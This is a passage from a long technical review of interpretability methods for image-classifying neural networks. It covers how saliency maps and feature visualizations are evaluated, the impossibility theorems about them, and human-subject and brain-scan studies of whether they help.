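To test this on actual saliency methods, Song and colleagues took finished maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. These operations use nothing except the map, so they can't add information about the network. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states this precisely:

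$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the processed map, and $Z$ the network and the saliency method. $I$ measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Yet across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the largest-value filter improved it in 74.

They also constructed a case where the ROAR score improves while the map loses all its information about the network. Each image consists of two independent random bits, and the label is the first bit. The saliency method applied to the network marks the first bit as important half of the time and the second bit the other half, so deleting the marked bit leaves the label readable in half of the cases. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that marks the first bit regardless of the network, deletion always destroys the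 label, which gives a perfect ROAR score.

Across the unprocessed maps, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ accounted for between 82 and 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that smoothness alone produced the ranking, since smoother maps could also be more accurate. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence, although its results are mostly counts of changes in each direction, and some of those changes were small.

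Rong and colleagues had already identified another effect of shape in 2022. The outline of the deleted region can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would, which keeps accuracy high. They proposed a modified test, ROAD, to reduce such effects. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

All this makes the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. The random ranking also removed scattered pixels, so it was a weak baseline, and random patches of a similar shape would have been a fairer one. The randomization tests showed that guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on a network's top layers, yet applying the two methods to it produced the lowest accuracies on Birdsnap, about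 5.2 per cent. A method may therefore get a good ROAR score just by finding the bird.

### Different networks with the same scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients has both, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

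A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image $x$ and the output for the baseline $b$, the reference input:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, b, x) = f(x) - f(b).$$

(If the baseline is a collection of inputs, $f(b)$ is the average output over the collection.) Linearity concerns networks whose output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a network the score that the feature would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable, and inventors of saliency methods have often advertised them.

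Take a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, and compare two functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.75. \end{cases}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 for each function. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, which for $g$ is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 1$. If $x$ then increases from 1 to 1.01, $f$ rises to 1.01 but $g$ falls to 0.98. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

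A score of zero can also mislead, because a function can be sensitive to an input that receives no attribution. Let $k(x) = 1 - x$ below 0.5 and $k(x) = x$ from 0.5 upwards. The attribution is 0 because $k$ equals 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but over the upper half of the range $k$ is identical to $f$ and just as sensitive to $x$.

For the theorem, suppose that a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of a correct answer for networks of the first kind, taken for the worst such network. Sensitivity is the same for the second kind. Then, for any rule the user might follow,

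$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. In the example, a user who sees an attribution of 1 and answers "falls" with probability $p$ is right for $g$ with probability $p$ and right for $f$ with probability $1 - p$. The limit arises because these two probabilities always sum to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two behaviours and any score. They fix the function near the input and change it somewhere between there and the baseline to produce the required score. This works if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black image normally does, and if the networks can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks can.

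The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores might still be a good guide to the functions that ordinary training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under a mild condition on the baseline the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of the image collections MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the last of which contains small colour photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded the effect. Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction and relative size of the effect about as well as chance. The same was true of scores from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple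 linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input.

The theorem also covers groups of features, but these image experiments tested only single pixels. Few people who look at a heat map want to know what one pixel does, and the scores might have been more useful if summed over a region. On tabular data, such as credit records, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did clearly better than chance in some tests.

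The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. By definition, the gradient correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change to one feature. Srinivas and Fleuret had proved in 2019 that no saliency map can generally both account for the complete output and depend only weakly on the input. By weak dependence, they mean that the map stays the same wherever the network computes the same linear function.

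Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The scores correctly describe how the total built up from zero, but a reader who uses them to judge which input the output is more sensitive to will be wrong at (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5).

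Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: state exactly what you want to know, then run the network on altered inputs and look. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. Trying $n$ random values detects such an effect with probability of at least

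$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raises a false alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs of the network are enough for 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, however. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same question takes about 20,000 runs. Someone who already suspects the watermark can do it far more cheaply, by adding the whole mark to a few hundred images and counting how many answers change.

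### Planted shortcuts

Researchers test saliency maps by training a network to rely on a shortcut, using direct queries like this to confirm that it does, and then checking whether the maps reveal the shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They computed saliency maps with fifteen methods and compared them with an ideal map that marks all of the background and none of the animal. For thirteen methods, the structural similarity (SSIM, as in the randomization tests) was between 0.44 and 0.70. Two random maps would score close to zero, so this is a fairly broad positive result for saliency maps.

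The exceptions were squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the two methods that did best under ROAR. They scored 0.063 and 0.075. Adebayo and colleagues also used a softer standard, which weights the ideal map by the map each method produces for the background alone. These two methods scored highest on that standard, with 0.89 and 0.98. Their maps probably mark a few spots in the background very strongly, so they don't look much like an evenly filled map.

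The maps were little use for spotting wrong labels by eye, because they looked similar whether the network had learned the wrong label or the correct one. The team flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the network's answers and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds. Most people who rated the second network said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they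 expected, so the maps did arouse suspicion, but some testers recommended the network anyway. Testers rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because the answers were visibly wrong.

In that experiment the researchers knew where to look. A second study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), examined the harder case of a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them to the class with the planted signal. They counted a network as sound if this figure stayed below 10 per cent for every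 signal.

For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, they made three comparisons, again with structural similarity:

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
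| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (top row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less strongly, when the network ignores it (middle row). On dog photographs, the gradient even highlighted the tag more strongly for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A user who sees a bright tag on the map therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. For the blurred background, no method revealed the fault reliably, even when the researchers knew about it.

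The bottom row is meant to test whether maps of ordinary images would alert a developer to the fault, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not. That seems right for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change. The other three methods have similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak on the paper's own scale, so their maps do differ. However, there is no comparison between two sound networks, whose maps might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, uses a new measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Still, a measurable difference between the maps of a faulty and a sound network is of limited help to a developer who has only the faulty one.

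The same study included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They too rated whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier, and only some of them were warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't warned, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The median for a sound network stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad, so the method was an improvement, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The warning made no difference to the SmoothGrad group's median. The only group whose median fell to 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "tag".

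Saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that a network told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known shortcut and found that squared SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients was the most promising way to reveal it. But once someone suspects a shortcut, pasting it into other images is usually quicker and gives a clearer answer. Maps are more useful for suggesting what to test, where false alarms matter less.

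### Whether maps help people

The case of the wolves also gives the best evidence that people can learn from saliency maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and measured how well they could predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw saliency maps while studying but not while predicting. One group never saw a map. Another saw a heat map of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the network, to test whether heat maps help merely by keeping people interested.

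The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves largely by the background, but nobody told the participants about the snow. The network misclassified half of the examples, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict its answer. After the third round, participants without maps predicted 62.9 per cent of the answers correctly. Accuracy was 84.1 per cent with Grad-CAM, 78.1 with occlusion (the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus) and 78.0 with SmoothGrad. With the heat map made without the network, it was 61.4 per cent, slightly lower than with no map.

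The conditions differed from those in the 2022 study, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The shortcut was a large part of the pictures that people studied, and the mix of right and wrong answers gave them something to explain. In the comparison of untagged X-rays, the shortcut wasn't in the picture, so no map could highlight it.

The second task was to tell two families of leaves apart, which most people cannot do. The improvement was smaller. People without maps reached 78.6 per cent by the third round, and those with SmoothGrad reached 86.3. The plain gradient, one of the weakest methods for the wolves, was among the best for the leaves. The third task used a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped. The Grad-CAM group scored 54.1 per cent in the final round, compared with 58.8 for people without maps, a difference too small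 to mean much.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps didn't help with the foxes because the highlighted regions of the two classes looked too similar. A map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts. If it highlights snow behind one animal and grass behind the other, the viewer can mostly tell from the location what the network is using. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, their colour or the fur around them. The fox maps were not less faithful, at least as measured by how fast the network's score drops when the top-ranked pixels are removed. Across the tasks where maps helped, methods that did well on this measure tended, if anything, to be less useful to people. The similarity explanation is tentative because there were only three tasks, but it would account for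 why maps seem to work best on backgrounds.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a more practical use of saliency maps, helping people decide whether to accept a network's answer. The 320 participants saw an image, the top answer of a ResNet-34 and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image by the network's measure. As in Colin's study, one group saw a heat map of the most prominent object, produced by a separate program that did not use the ResNet-34.

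The test images included correct answers, mistakes, and images that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network. These are the percentages of decisions that people got right, for general ImageNet pictures and for dog breeds:

| What people saw besides the answer | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
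| Confidence and the network-free heat map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, so a map made without using the network helped people about as much as the two meant to explain it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps than with no map. Seeing similar images helped people on ImageNet but made them do worse on dog breeds, probably because laypeople can't tell mountain dogs apart any better from four pictures than from one.

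Heat maps did better on unaltered photographs when Nguyen and colleagues weighted easy and hard images by how often they occur. Automatically accepting ImageNet answers above a fixed confidence gave 80.79 per cent correct decisions. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79 per cent, and the best heat-map group reached 88.77. However, the heat maps again included the network-free map, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the decision. Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the task. The five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent and the six with similar images averaged 76.67. This agrees with the main ImageNet result, but the sample is very small.

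Grad-CAM has a well-established ability to find the rough position of an object. For example, it scores well on the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Developers of saliency methods often report such scores as evidence of quality. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people made better decisions when the map was better placed. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset. People often made the right decision with a map that missed the object, and a well-placed map didn't help much.

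Rough localisation seems better suited to medicine, where doctors want to know where the disease is. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared the output of several saliency methods on chest X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all of them did worse than other radiologists who marked the same images. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the X-ray.

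A saliency map may match a radiologist's outline poorly for two reasons. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, the map may miss an object that the network uses, or the network may use something that people would not. If a map for "pneumonia" highlights a corner of the X-ray, the saliency method may have failed, or the network may be using the hospital tag. Researchers can tell which by covering the tag and running the network again, but not by comparing the map with the outline.

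## Feature visualization, or images made to excite a unit

Saliency maps show which parts of an image affected a network's output, but not which features the network responded to there. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is meant to show those features by generating synthetic images that excite a chosen unit. Much of the later work on circuits, including a study of curve detectors, relied on these images.

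### How the program builds an image

The standard method comes from *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article on GoogLeNet. It uses the loop that Erhan and colleagues introduced, which starts from random noise and backpropagates from a target value to the pixels to find how to change each one slightly so that the target increases. The article repeats this step 2,560 times. For a channel, the target is usually its average activation over all positions, and for a class it is the logit.

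For example, a unit might measure the contrast between two neighbouring pixels, $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the starting noise is $(0.6, 0.5)$, the activation is 0.1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the program brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. With steps of 0.1, the image becomes $(0.7, 0.4)$, then $(0.8, 0.3)$, and eventually $(1, 0)$. This final image, a white pixel beside a black one, is a reasonably accurate picture of what the unit detects.

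The same procedure on a deep network mostly fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit far more than they should and never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* compares them to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Pooling and filters that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the program runs long enough, something the unit does detect usually appears too, but the noise dominates. To get a readable picture, researchers have to restrict the search, and every restriction adds something that didn't come from the unit.

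### What the corrections add

The oldest correction is a penalty, or regularizer. Instead of the activation alone, the program maximises

$$h(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ measures something undesirable about the image and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine noise.

In the two-pixel example, let $d = x_1 - x_2$ and let the penalty be $d^2$. The program then maximises $d - \lambda d^2$, which peaks at $d = 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the climb stops at a contrast of 0.5, and with $\lambda = 2$ at 0.25. In both cases, more contrast would have raised the unit's activation further. The contrast in the finished picture therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chose. In real images, the penalty also removes real edges along with the noise. Some researchers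 blur the image with a filter that spares edges, which helps a little.

With random transformations, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent and rotates it by up to 5 degrees before each step. A noise pattern that depends on lining up exactly with the network's grid stops exciting the unit after a small shift, but a dog's ear still excites it. However, the resulting picture tends to hide any real sensitivity the unit has to exact position or angle.

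*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off for images of whole classes in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that divides the picture into patches. The 2017 method's transformations make images easier for people to read, but they also made them much weaker stimuli. Without the transformations, the average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4. The images' distance from real photographs also rose, from 259 to 312.5 on a standard measure.

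A third correction changes how the program searches the space of images. It represents the image as a sum of waves (a Fourier representation) instead of a grid of pixels, and rescales the waves so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy. It also removes the usual correlations between colours, as measured in the training photographs. The resulting images are much cleaner. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the correction only speeds up the search or also leads to a different image.

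The strongest correction is a learned image prior. Researchers first train a second network to generate realistic pictures, then search only among the pictures it can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but researchers cannot tell which parts came from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if a unit responds to dog ears, a generator trained on photographs may well add the rest of the dog.

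The program can also make several images at once and score them higher the more they differ from each other. This diversity term corrected the misreading of the dog-fur unit as a head detector. However, it can also add unrelated objects to the images, such as stray eyes.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a compact account of what a penalty does. Maximising $h - \lambda R$ is the same as finding the highest point of

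$$e^{h(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are likely. With total variation, the assumption is that smooth images are more likely. A viewer sees only the combined result and can't separate the two factors.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledged this and arranged the options along a scale. With no correction, the program produces adversarial noise. The more closely the corrections tie the image to real photographs, the more the method resembles searching the dataset for the photographs that excite the unit most. These natural exemplars have no artefacts, but a photograph of an eye usually includes a face as well, so they may not show which of the two excites the unit. The article argued for synthetic images on this basis, which makes natural exemplars the obvious baseline to compare them with.

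### Whether people can predict a unit's response

By 2020 there were signs, including ratings collected by Gale and colleagues, that people struggled with the synthetic pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first experiment on whether the pictures help people predict how a unit inside the network will respond.

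The experiment used GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In each trial, a participant saw nine images on one side of the screen that excite a channel strongly, and nine on the other side that excite it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that excites the channel more strongly, and random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

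Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images from the 2017 method. With natural exemplars, they were correct 92 per cent of the time, more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they were close to chance. The team had intended the exemplars as a simple baseline and was surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

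A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, with scores of 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many published figures, they scored about 65 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 with a photograph. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units selected for the 2017 article as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than units chosen at random, so selective publication doesn't seem to explain much of the method's reputation.

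The comparison may have favored photographs, because the test images were also photographs, chosen because they activated the unit very strongly or very weakly. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is a reasonable defense, but the 2017 argument about causes remains partly untested. If every strongly activating photograph contains both an eye and a face, someone can match photographs perfectly without knowing which of the two the unit detects.

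In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate the two. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

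The team recruited 323 people online. Each saw one kind of reference image:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars
- five exemplars and four synthetic images
- nine exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

Participants were right 68 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 66 to 67 per cent with the three alternatives, and 60 per cent with no references. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers did all the trials themselves and also performed about equally well with every kind of reference.

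The synthetic images helped, but only by eight percentage points over having no reference images. People without references could still use common sense to guess that a unit responds to the main object in a photograph more often than to the sky behind it. Natural exemplars no longer did better than synthetic images, as they had in the earlier task, which may mean that synthetic images isolate causes a little better. But the synthetic images didn't do better than natural exemplars either, even on a task built around their supposed advantage.

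Both experiments used a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the first task again with nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images rather than ImageNet's 1.3 million.

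With natural exemplars, people scored around 80 per cent for every network. Natural exemplars also beat synthetic images in every network where the team compared the two. Bigger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret, and with synthetic images they were, if anything, harder. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave noticeably better synthetic images than an ordinary one, which supports the idea that the noise problem and adversarial examples are related. Natural exemplars were still much more helpful for that network.

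The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range. The reference images stayed the same. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile. That is still far from a typical image, although about 13,000 photographs in a collection the size of ImageNet would excite the unit more. Yet performance with synthetic images fell almost to chance. With natural exemplars, it dropped steeply and kept falling as the team moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles.

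The test photographs might have triggered a second behaviour of the unit that the references didn't cover. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, without a separate bump at the top. The simpler reading is that people can learn about a unit's most extreme responses from both kinds of reference image, but much less about its other responses. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version weren't reliably easy in the harder ones.

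### Whether the network treats the image like a photograph

People might do poorly with synthetic images just because the pictures look strange. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a test without people, which checked whether InceptionV1 processes a synthetic image of a cat the way it processes a photograph of one.

They chose units in the last layer, because there the right answer is known: the unit for "tabby cat" should respond to tabby cats. They made a synthetic image for each class, ran it through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these activations with those for photographs. For each layer they computed

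$$\frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the correlation between a class's synthetic image and photographs of that class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the synthetic image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

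The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a synthetic image can have odd colours and still show a cat. But scores were also low in layers that *Feature Visualization* and related work describe as responding to parts of objects, where a good synthetic image of a cat should activate the same units as a photograph of one. The synthetic image seems to activate the final unit largely through a different path in the network.

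One weakness of this measure is that a rank correlation includes every activation in a layer, whether or not it contributes to the class. A synthetic image that activated only the few channels that matter for cats, and left out background such as a sofa or carpet, might score low because it was selective. Geirhos and colleagues treat the check as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend the pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations almost at will without changing how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

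### What the extremes leave open

Better corrections might bring a synthetic image's path through the network closer to that of a photograph, but they can't remove a more basic limit. Feature visualization searches for the input that makes a function highest, and sometimes also the input that makes it lowest. These two points reveal very little about the function's values in between.

Take two functions of a single input between 0 and 1:

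$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = x^{0.1}.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a perfect feature visualization gives identical results for the two. At $x = 0.5$, however, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.93. Any prediction for $x = 0.5$ based on the visualization will therefore be off by at least 0.46 for one of the functions. With more extreme exponents, such as 1,000 and 0.001, this minimum error approaches 0.5.

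Geirhos and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let $f$ turn an image into an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose that a user knows the two extreme images and the activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ that they produce. Predicting the halfway value for every other image then gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This rule takes no insight, but the theorem shows that no other rule for turning the extremes into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. For every $f$ and every rule, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some image. The result holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only rise with each input, as both examples above do. A companion theorem shows that the extremes aren't even enough to guarantee a correct answer about whether an image's activation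 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The guarantee holds only for very simple functions. A straight line in one variable is determined by its two endpoints, but this fails with two variables. For example, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both run from 0 at $(0, 0)$ to 1 at $(1, 1)$, but at $(1, 0)$ the first equals 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the user knows that the function changes slowly everywhere, the user can answer the coarse question about maximum or minimum.

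The result concerns the worst case, as does the impossibility theorem for saliency scores, which shares an author with it. Training might produce units whose responses weaken gradually as an image moves away from the ideal, and then the extreme images would be a fair guide. In the human experiments, people who saw extreme images predicted other extreme images well, so real units aren't arbitrary functions. But their accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, which suggests that extreme images are a guide only to responses near the extreme.

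The limit also applies to natural exemplars if people look only at the top few. But a dataset contains photographs at every level of activation, which people can also examine. *Feature Visualization* already listed this as an advantage of real images.

### Images that drive brains

The best evidence that these images capture something real comes from neuroscience. If a synthetic image only exploited quirks of one network, it should have no special effect on a brain. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested this with brain scans in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*.

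They started with brain scans recorded while people watched film clips. They ran the same clips through Inception v3 and fitted a linear model that predicts activity at each point in the brain's visual areas from about 78,000 of the network's activations. This in effect adds a layer to the network, with one unit for each point in the brain. They could then apply the 2017 method to one of these units, or to the average over a whole brain region, to generate an image that should excite that point or region.

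The images matched what neuroscientists already knew about the regions. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene areas contained buildings and streets. When two people viewed the images in a scanner, four of the five target regions in each person responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant for three regions in one person and for one region in the other. Images made from the predicted responses of four people had the same effect in four others, with significant differences in three of the five regions.

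Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had done something similar with monkeys in 2019. According to Shinkle and Lescroart, the team based its predictions on a single layer of a network and produced images that excited neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system.

In these experiments, the images had a predicted effect on a separate system, which most interpretability methods are never tested for. The results show that the optimised images contain features that brains also respond to, but not that a person can work out from such an image what else the region responds to. In the 2025 scans, the comparison images were synthetic ones made for other regions, so a well-chosen photograph of a face might have driven the face area just as strongly.

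### Newer methods

The 2017 method grew up on GoogLeNet and works badly on many later networks. Fel and colleagues found one reason when they analysed its images for a vision transformer: compared with photographs, the images had far too much energy in the fine waves. Their own method, MACO, removes the choice. Every image is a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). MACO fixes the strengths at their average over natural photographs and lets the program adjust only the positions:

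$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big),$$

where $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. The program can still decide where edges go, which is mostly what people use to recognise objects, but it can't pile up fine noise.

Fel and colleagues used MACO and the 2017 method to make images for the classes of three networks, then tested them on six other classifiers. In all 18 combinations, accuracy was higher for the MACO images (48 to 97 per cent) than for those made with the 2017 method (20 to 64 per cent). This is good evidence that the images contain more than the quirks of one network.

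They also repeated the occlusion experiment with 174 people, using units in the last layer of three networks. In a pilot with the square placed as in the 2021 study, people who saw no visualizations were right 83 per cent of the time, because in one of the copies the square often covered only background. The team therefore moved that square onto another object, or onto a different part of the same one. In the main study, MACO images multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 or 2.5, depending on whether the image faded out its less important areas. People shown images from the 2017 method didn't differ significantly from people shown none. No group saw natural exemplars, so the study doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

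*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The reference images are either photographs of a class or the patches that most excite an inner unit.

Suppose a channel for eyes has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a typical photograph. Maximization tends to push all four towards 5 and fill the picture with eyes. VITAL sorts the values from the photograph and the generated image, then pulls the image's values towards 0, 0, 1 and 5, so one strong eye remains. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, to keep out things like the grass behind an animal. It computes that relevance with LRP, the saliency method that in some versions gave nearly the same map for different classes.

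The pictures are far easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues showed images for the classes of a ResNet-50 to CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text. These are the percentages it named correctly on the first attempt:

| Images | Named correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.11 |
| VITAL | 66.62 |
| MACO | 12.87 |
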